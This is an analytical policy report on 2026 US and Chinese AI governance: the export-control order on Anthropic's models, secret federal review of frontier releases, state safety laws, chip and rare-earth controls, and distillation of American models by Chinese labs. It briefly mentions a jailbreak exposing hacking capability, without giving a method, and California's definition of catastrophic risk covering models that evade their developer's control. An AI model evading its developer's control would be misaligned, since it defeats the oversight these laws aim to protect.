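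Members of Congress also asked, in a letter of 18 June, whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires for newly controlled technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

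Free speech law could also limit such orders. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections.

Courts may never settle these questions. Anthropic cooperated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over losing access, but Commerce has since lifted the order. The 2018 act also exempts most export decisions from the usual rules for judicial review, so a challenger would probably have to argue that the department broke the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. The legal theory looks stronger for foreign staff with access to the weights than for ordinary customers, who were almost all of the people the order affected.

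### GPT-5.6 and the choice of early users

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, went through a different process. On 26 June the company released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

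No public legal order required OpenAI to wait. But Commerce had shown two weeks earlier what could happen to a lab that refused a request, and Anthropic's models were still under export controls. OpenAI may also have wanted to keep a good relationship with an important customer. Either reason would explain why it agreed, and outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered.

Officials then began to influence who got new models early, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by ChinaTechNews, cites two people familiar with the matter for this. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. Both accounts could be accurate, since officials can clear the first users without formally approving the release.

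### The case for acting, and the charge of licensing without rules

The government's best argument is speed. If a flaw in a public model gives attackers a working weapon, officials can't spend months on a public consultation while people use it. A warning in advance would also tell attackers where to look. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, though critical of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law.

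The argument depends on how serious the jailbreak was, and the government has published no evidence about that. CyberScoop reports that older commercial models, open-source models and Chinese models already had the capabilities described to officials. If so, removing Fable did not protect anyone from attackers willing to use another model. Officials may have had classified evidence that would change this conclusion, but they have not said enough for anyone to check.

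Critics from the left and the right call the result a licensing system. Dean Ball, a former White House official who worked on the 2025 AI Action Plan, argued when Trump signed the June order that it really set up involuntary preapproval. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he writes that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved him right. The Cato Institute (2026) calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and objects that no lab could have expected export controls, since the White House had never mentioned them as a possibility.

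The word "licensing" fits some of these events better than others. Anthropic needed an actual licence during those 19 days, whereas OpenAI followed a request that it could in theory have refused. Whether later models are subject to licensing depends on what the secret framework requires and what happens to a lab that stays out. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description of June and July 2026. It is reasonable to suspect that it has continued since then, but the public cannot confirm this.

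The critics worry most about favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but excludes the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has alleged that this happened. But the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court when Lutnick sent his letter, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, so even a sound decision was bound to look like punishment. Clear published criteria would have protected the company, and would also have protected the government from that suspicion.

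The order also did harm abroad. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said after the shutdown that it is "never a good idea to have one option".

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more hopeful. It argues that the order's classified benchmark is something any workable mandatory system would need, because a government cannot regulate dangerous models until it can measure them. That is true of the test itself, but the test doesn't help a developer who can't see the threshold.

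### What was still secret

The framework was complete by early August 2026, but the White House shared the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The June order classified the benchmark but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so keeping the framework private was the officials' choice.

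The review reportedly covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). If so, an open-weight model with the same hacking ability would escape review, although no one could recall it after release. Washington may find this gap hard to close, since Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave it only limited room to regulate open-weight models. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and smaller labs fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

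Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents in September. The government handed over 132 pages that month, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found, citing national security and commercial confidentiality, among other grounds. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of these records. One is the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling labs which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release. The government says these partners came from confidential customer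 lists it had received.

Those messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing early users more than a month before the framework was finished. They kept doing so after GPT-5.6 was generally released. This is the best public evidence that selecting partners became routine, but it doesn't show whether officials ever rejected a name that a lab proposed.

### What the states and the testing centre add

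The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024, and other leading labs have since agreed to take part, according to the James Madison Institute. Participation is voluntary, and the centre can share its findings with a lab but cannot block a launch. The June order gives the main decision to the NSA and only a consulting role to the centre's parent agency.

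State laws make labs disclose more but don't require them to get approval before they release a model. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that help with biological and other weapons, and models that evade their developer's control. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that takes in billions of dollars a month. New York passed a similar law in December 2025 that requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

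The federal government has tried to weaken state AI regulation. An executive order of December 2025 sought to preempt or penalise state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law, and that a draft bill in Congress would temporarily suspend some state laws. Chinese labs face much less uncertainty about which rules will apply, because local rules in China are invalid if they contradict national ones.

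### Comparing the two systems

| | China | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|
| When officials act | Before public launch | Before early access, if the lab takes part; after launch with Fable 5 |
| Time taken | Often months, with no firm deadline for chatbots | Up to 30 days before partners get access; GPT-5.6 was cleared 12 days after its preview |
| Published criteria | Detailed standards, but officials also use their own unpublished questions | None; the benchmark, threshold and framework are all withheld |
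| Main risks tested | Political and illegal content, discrimination | Hacking ability |
| Appeal | Administrative review or a lawsuit, in theory | Little court review of export orders; no known appeal under the framework |
| Penalty | Suspension and fines | Civil and criminal penalties for breaking an export order |

China's system is easier to plan for, because a lab can read the standard, run the tests and allow for a few months' delay. American delays have been much shorter so far, but a lab could not have predicted them. A predictable delay is probably easier for most companies to manage, though a frontier lab whose model may be out of date within months could reasonably prefer to risk an unpredictable delay in the United States.

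Neither country offers a company much protection if officials are wrong. A Chinese lab can ask for administrative review or go to court, but it would be challenging a regulator it will need again for its next model. An American lab can complain publicly, as Anthropic did within hours of the letter, and members of Congress can demand answers. That pressure may have helped end the shutdown quickly, although it had no formal role in the decision.

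Each system has a large safety gap. China tests thoroughly for harms that matter to the party and leaves catastrophic risks mostly to guidance. The American order deals with one catastrophic risk, cyberattacks, and does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a wider shift from making AI systems safe to protecting against security threats.

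Both systems also focus their checks on release, so a lab that keeps a powerful model for its own use can avoid most of them. The Chinese rules exempt internal use, and the American review is timed to a planned release. California goes further on internal use than either national government by requiring the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they have made of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

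## Controls on chips, minerals, models and companies that cross borders

Until June 2026, when Washington used export law against Anthropic's models, it had used that law mainly to keep advanced chips out of China. China has its own controls on rare earths, the metals in the strongest magnets, and is tightening its control over AI technology and the people who develop it. The American controls have left Chinese labs short of computing power, but by late 2026 Chinese officials were also holding back hundreds of thousands of chips that Washington had approved for sale.

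### From a chip's speed to a licence

An American exporter must first check whether a chip is powerful enough to need a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measures this mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold for China is 4,800. A second test divides TPP by the chip's area, so that buyers can't get round the limit by linking many small chips.

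If a chip needs a licence, whether the exporter gets one depends on the review policy. BIS refuses almost every application under a "presumption of denial", but exporters have a real chance of approval under case-by-case review.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,800 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | No licence needed until April 2025; licences available from that summer |
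| H200 | 15,800 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case by case |
| B200 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a rule about goods leaving American ports would not cover most of them. The foreign direct product rule applies American export law to foreign-made chips that depend on certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some of these, so TSMC needs the US government's permission to send an advanced AI chip to a Chinese customer.

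However, a factory may not know who its real customer is. Another company ordered large numbers of chips from TSMC that ended up in Huawei's Ascend processors. Since January 2025, factories have had to presume that an advanced chip is meant for a data centre, and so needs a licence, unless they have good grounds to think otherwise.

Washington also restricts the machines that make chips. Only the Dutch company ASML builds extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and it has never been allowed to ship one to China. Chan told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that Chinese factories print the same circuits with older machines in several passes, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*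 (2024) extended US controls on foreign-made equipment and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that supply an AI processor with data.

### Redesigned chips and reversed decisions

The first broad controls date from 7 October 2022, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. The original rule covered chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the modified chip to China as the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of R1, on about 2,000 H800s.

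BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. It was weak at arithmetic but had very fast memory, which often matters more for running a finished model. Thresholds often have this problem, because a company can design a chip to fall just below them and the chip may still be good at the work the rule was meant to restrict.

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to control chips worldwide through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework also introduced the first control on model weights, which applied to certain advanced closed models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

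The Commerce Department had already blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 by requiring a licence for them. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration said it would grant the licences. Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal in which China would resume exports of magnets. He also said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, which gave Beijing a reason not to let them buy it.

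### The 15 per cent share and the tariff that replaced it

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. The arrangement raised very little. Nvidia told investors that the government had published no rule for collecting the money, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025 because Chinese officials discouraged purchases. The legal basis was weak, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications.

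The government found a sturdier method for the H200, a far better chip that Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, offers case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. This review is available only for exports from the United States, and an independent American laboratory must first test samples from every shipment. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States on their way to China, and the government charges a 25 per cent tariff when they enter.

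BIS attached other conditions. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and the exporter must certify that these sales will not delay any American order. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and list any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the tariff applied to the full price, it brought in about $600 million. The government earned money from sales it was also supposed to judge on security grounds, much as it would if it held shares in a lab it regulated. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up the approvals. Its three sources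 do not link that pressure to the revenue, and Nvidia had also lobbied for the sales.

### Chips that Beijing would not let in

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Deliveries were still negligible in July 2026 (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips arrived in August, when Beijing began to issue import licences case by case. Washington was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 H200s, but most of these chips reportedly had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

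By November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, and about 600,000 more were stored in Hong Kong. Storing them there complies with both governments' rules, because American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, while Beijing's restriction covers only the mainland. The stored chips would have more than twelve times the AI computing power projected for all of Guizhou in 2026. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume.

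Chinese companies wanted these chips. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes a dispute between Chinese officials who want faster AI development and security officials who see American chips as a stopgap at most. Aidan Powers-Riggs adds in the same piece that buying the H200 means relying on Taiwan, where TSMC makes it.

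The H200 restrictions followed a year of pressure to buy Chinese chips. In July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In September the regulator told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, and Reuters reported in November that state-funded data centres had to use domestic AI chips. Vouchers that make computing on Chinese hardware cheaper, as in the city of Beijing, also encourage companies to use Chinese chips but leave the choice to them.

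### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese lab that cannot import a chip can rent one in another country. For years this was largely legal, because the lab received only computing time and the chip stayed with its owner. BIS moved to restrict this in November 2026 with a rule that treats large-scale remote access much like shipping the chip.

Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. About 760 H200 chips would reach it, far fewer than are used to train frontier models. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over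 several sites if those sites pool their computing power.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS now also requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to China. American-owned data centres there are largely exempt.

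BIS had already confirmed on 31 May that the chip licence requirements apply to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any country, according to the trade-law note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). The November rule matters more because it covers customers who never own a chip.

The rule exposed a split in the administration. In the official announcement, BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, though agencies rarely attribute their own rules to others. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

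The same rule formally abolished most of the Biden framework, including its category for model weights. The US government therefore has no general export rule for weights and can restrict a model only with narrower tools, such as the letter it sent to Anthropic.

### Rare earths and the truce

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets, which motors, missiles, hard drives and chipmaking machines need. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced very high tariffs, Beijing began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. It issued licences slowly, and within weeks some car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan had to stop production.

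On 9 October 2025 China greatly expanded its controls. It added five more metals and claimed authority over foreign-made goods in which controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. A factory in Germany could therefore need Beijing's permission to sell to a customer in Texas. China had copied the logic of the American foreign direct product rule. It would individually review licence applications connected with advanced chips or with AI that had military potential.

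Ten days earlier, the United States had extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by firms already on it, which affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. Trump responded to China's new controls by threatening 100 per cent tariffs. After he and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, China paused its October controls for a year, and a Federal Register (2025) notice suspended the American ownership rule until 9 November 2026. China kept its April 2025 licensing rules in place.

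The truce has lasted through short extensions. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls, but only until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). A week later, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States published its rule on remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (蔺, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, 2026), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

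Beijing's actions were milder. Although the chip dispute remained unresolved at the summit (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026), days later China extended its suspension of a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said Beijing blames the new curbs on divisions in Washington and regards Trump as its best option (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). That would explain why Beijing kept the truce going.

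### Founders, Manus and a draft list

Chinese officials also try to keep AI expertise in the country. In early 2025 American newspapers reported that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that Washington might detain them, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at America's request in 2018. No published rule sets out who needs permission to travel.

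The start-up Manus tested how far this control reaches. Its founders and early engineers worked in China, and it became famous in March 2025 for an AI agent that could carry out long tasks. That summer it moved its headquarters to Singapore and closed most of its Chinese operations. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

China's commerce ministry opened a review of the acquisition of Manus in January 2026. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had stopped two of the company's founders from leaving China. The state planning agency prohibited the acquisition in April and ordered the parties to unwind it. Manus was legally a Singaporean company by then, but Beijing still had power over its founders and considered the technology Chinese.

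The timing fits party-state capitalism better than Yang and Zhang's platform state, because AI agents had been on the market for barely a year. By acting so early, Beijing may drive other founders to leave China sooner, before they have built anything it wants to keep.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed more formal rules. Its draft would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public would be exempt, and the ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese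 AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

China's draft would protect the model itself but let foreigners use it remotely, whereas the United States has recently acted against remote use of both Anthropic's models and Nvidia's chips. The Chinese approach suits companies that want foreign customers, and it would have let a service like Manus keep selling abroad.

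### Shortage, smuggling and Chinese chips

Chinese lab leaders have complained about a shortage of chips for years. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said its problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs could devote huge amounts of computing power to new research while his team used most of its own to serve customers. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it warned that a shortage of high-end computing power limited how many people could use the larger version. Labs have some reason to exaggerate the shortage, because it excuses weak results and attracts subsidies. But DeepSeek turned away paying customers, which it would be less likely to do if it had enough chips.

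Lower spending also contributes to China's chip shortage. Chan notes that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer than American companies did.

Smuggling has filled some of the gap. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the restricted Nvidia chips that had reached China needed more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip, with its cooling and networking, uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips. The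 two estimates use different methods and cover different periods, so they don't show how fast smuggling has grown.

Criminal cases confirm that the trade exists but provide little evidence of its size. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers to China through South-East Asia. On 29 November, Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said only that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

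Rented computing power may have mattered as much. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled within about two weeks of the remote-access rule. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train more models at home and run them from data centres abroad.

Chinese chipmakers have meanwhile gained market share at home. They held nearly 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, about half of it Huawei's, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by Chan. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90 per cent. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, and Cambricon planned to make 500,000 of its own. In June 2025 Kessler had told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

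These are company plans, and chip counts don't reflect differences in quality. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips and outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, but it uses about four times as much electricity. China can supply that power more easily than most countries because it added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Manufacturing limits China more than electricity does. Chinese chipmakers aim to increase advanced chip production fivefold within one or two years, without ASML's best machines.

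### What supporters and critics predict

Supporters of the controls point out that computing power is the one input to AI that a government can count and stop at a border. A lab with less of it runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models and serves fewer customers. The case for controls is stronger if AI speeds up AI research, because a modest lead could then grow quickly. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes this possibility as central to the American debate in December 2026. If supporters are right, the gap between the best American and Chinese models should widen as American labs fill their new data centres, and Chinese labs should improve quickly whenever Washington relaxes the rules.

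Critics reply that the controls create a protected market for Huawei. A Chinese lab that can't count on Nvidia has to adapt its software to Chinese chips, and each lab that does so makes those chips more useful to the next. Chan, who supports selective controls, thinks they slow China in the near term but may speed up its chip industry later. Huang called the controls a failure in 2025. If the critics are right, Chinese models should stay within months of American ones, and the Chinese share of the chip market should keep rising until China no longer needs the chips Washington withholds.

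Many people on both sides of the debate over the controls have money at stake. Nvidia loses sales because of them. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, has a chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued strongly for them.

The disagreement is largely about what limits Chinese chipmakers. If they can already sell every chip they make, H200 imports take few sales from Huawei, and blocking them mostly hurts Chinese labs. If instead Huawei needs guaranteed customers before it invests in factories and software, imports would slow it down. The production bottleneck supports the first view for 2026. But Beijing's decision to leave 600,000 chips in Hong Kong suggests that Chinese officials, who know their industry better than outsiders do, believe the second.

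That decision also makes the controls harder to judge. Part of the shortage in China since 2025 has been Beijing's choice, because officials discouraged purchases of the H20 and then held up the H200. The drive for self-reliance began before the AI chip controls of October 2022, with a national chip plan in 2014, and sped up after Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, so the AI chip controls are not its only cause.

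There is good evidence that the controls hinder Chinese labs in the near term. The evidence that they will backfire is weaker, because it depends on production targets that Chinese factories have not yet met. On this comparison, controls on chipmaking tools look better than controls on chips, because they limit the supply of substitute chips, while chip controls increase demand for them.

### Distillation as a leak

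A lab that lacks chips can save some of the cost of research by distilling a stronger model. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models and hiding where its requests came from. Eleven days later Anthropic named three Chinese labs, accused them of distilling its models, and published figures.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
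|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. It does not sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within a day. Anthropic said it had identified the labs from internet addresses, account details and information from other companies, but did not publish the underlying records.

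The three campaigns involved little data compared with what a lab uses for initial training. If each exchange averaged 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the campaigns would total about 50 billion tokens, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. DeepSeek's share of that 50 billion would be less than half a billion, too little to explain much of its progress.

But distilled data is most valuable late in training, when a lab teaches a model to reason, write code or use tools. A few million good examples can matter a great deal at that stage, especially if they show how a stronger model works through a problem. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could therefore have made a real difference. Anthropic also counted only the exchanges it caught on its own service.

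Chan takes the campaigns seriously but thinks they explain only part of Chinese progress. Distillation can improve a model only so much, and Chinese labs have published original methods that American researchers recognise, such as DeepSeek's way of processing long texts with less computation. CNBC's reporting, which Tao relays, treats distillation as more important. It suggests that limits on distillation, together with tighter access to chips, could widen the gap between the two countries' models through 2027.

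Part of the disagreement is about whether to explain Chinese labs' short lag behind American ones or their original work. Distillation helps a lab catch up on known skills more than it helps it develop new ones, so it can explain a short lag without explaining original work. Nobody outside the labs can measure how much distillation contributes, because the labs do not publish their training data. If American labs manage to block most distillation, the Chinese models released over the following year will be the best test so far of how much it contributed.

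Export controls are poorly suited to stopping distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. The developer can collect these answers through an ordinary paid service, one message at a time, and each looks much like an answer to any other customer. American labs have begun to share information about suspicious accounts, which may help more. Stricter identity checks would also burden honest users.

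### Access as a bargaining tool

Both governments say they restrict technology for national security, but both have traded those restrictions for other things. In May 2025 Washington required licences for chip-design software sold to China, then dropped the requirement in July as part of the deal on rare earths. It is hard to see how the software could have been a serious danger in May but safe six weeks later. China made a similar trade when it paused its October 2025 controls, which it had also justified by national security.

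China's mineral controls can do damage faster than US chip controls. A shortage of magnets can stop a car factory within weeks, and the owner will complain to politicians at once. A shortage of chips slows a lab over months or years, and outsiders may never see the model it could have built. Beijing's controls are therefore better for winning quick concessions, while Washington's are better for holding a rival back, provided they stay in place. Frequent bargaining hurts Washington more, since each pause in its controls gives Chinese companies time to buy and stockpile chips.

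Each time a country uses these controls, it also weakens them by pushing the other to build its own supply. The American government bought a stake in MP Materials to reduce its dependence on Chinese magnets, and China funds chip factories to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. Paul Triolo argues in DigiChina that both countries have overused this tactic and damaged companies without gaining stable leverage. The truce partly supports the opposite view, since the threat of mutual harm has so far kept both countries from returning to the confrontation of 2025.

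Private companies had more influence in Washington than in Beijing. Nvidia lobbied openly for permission to sell the H20 and the H200 to China and got it for both, although the remote-access rule shows the limits of that influence. Alibaba and ByteDance also wanted the H200, but they received only a fraction of what Washington would have let them buy. Neither government leaves the decision to the market. In October 2026 Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's commerce ministry condemned the order as discriminatory (People's Daily Online, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

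Rhodium Group expects Washington to end up somewhere between making deals with China and strictly enforcing US controls. Some decisions will have to be made soon, because China's pause on its October 2025 controls ends on 10 January 2027, and about five weeks later foreign data centres will need licences for their large Chinese customers.

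## Open models, everyday use and the contest for other countries' markets

Chinese labs are short of chips, but most of them publish the weights of at least some models, so companies with more chips can run those models instead. In July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Demand was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days. It published the weights on 27 July, and any company with enough hardware could then offer K3 from its own data centres. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their best models.

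### Why Chinese labs publish their weights

A small lab that publishes its weights can reach customers through computing power other companies paid for, as Kyle Chan explains in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The lab can still earn money from the model. Moonshot sells access to K3 through its own service, and the licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) cites reports that Moonshot's revenue from paid access tripled after the release. Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to attract customers to its cloud service.

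Openness also helps Chinese labs with customers who distrust them. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company could not enter the American market with a closed model because "people just don't accept your API", meaning its online service (Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). A customer who downloads the weights can run the model on its own machines without sending data to China.

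American labs have less need to do this. They can raise enough money to rent huge data centres, and much of their advantage comes from knowing how to train models at that scale. They keep their weights private partly to protect this knowledge, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, any cloud company could sell the same model for less.

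Both countries have exceptions. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and Google and Nvidia also publish some. Meta did more than any other American company to make open models popular, but by late 2025 it was reportedly planning to keep its next flagship closed, partly because Chinese labs had learned from its Llama models. In China, ByteDance keeps Doubao closed. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported in April 2026 that Alibaba and Zhipu were also keeping some new models closed because they needed revenue.

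That change has been only partial. DeepSeek published V4 the same month, and in November Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open-weight model in the world, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Chinese labs seem to be settling on selling some strong models and giving others away.

### A commercial choice that the state endorsed

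The Chinese government has long praised openness. Its 2017 AI plan used the phrase "open source and openness", but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that the plan's drafters could not have had today's language models in mind. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* argues that AI was probably a fringe issue for the central government until DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and that companies chose openness to catch up with American labs and win users quickly.

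Zhipu's history supports this. The company kept its flagship model closed in 2024, and its leaders changed their minds after seeing how famous R1 had made DeepSeek. ByteDance has kept its flagship closed and has suffered no visible penalty. The clearest official endorsements came later. The AI Plus policy of August 2025 called for a thriving open-source ecosystem, and Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that countries should encourage open source.

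The effect of the state's support is harder to judge. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes that support as a substantial cause of the models' success, though not the only one. ChinaTalk replies that officials have praised open models without paying for them. Hangzhou's reward of about one million yuan for opening a model would cover little of a frontier lab's costs. Cheap electricity, computing vouchers and state investment help labs whether or not they publish their weights.

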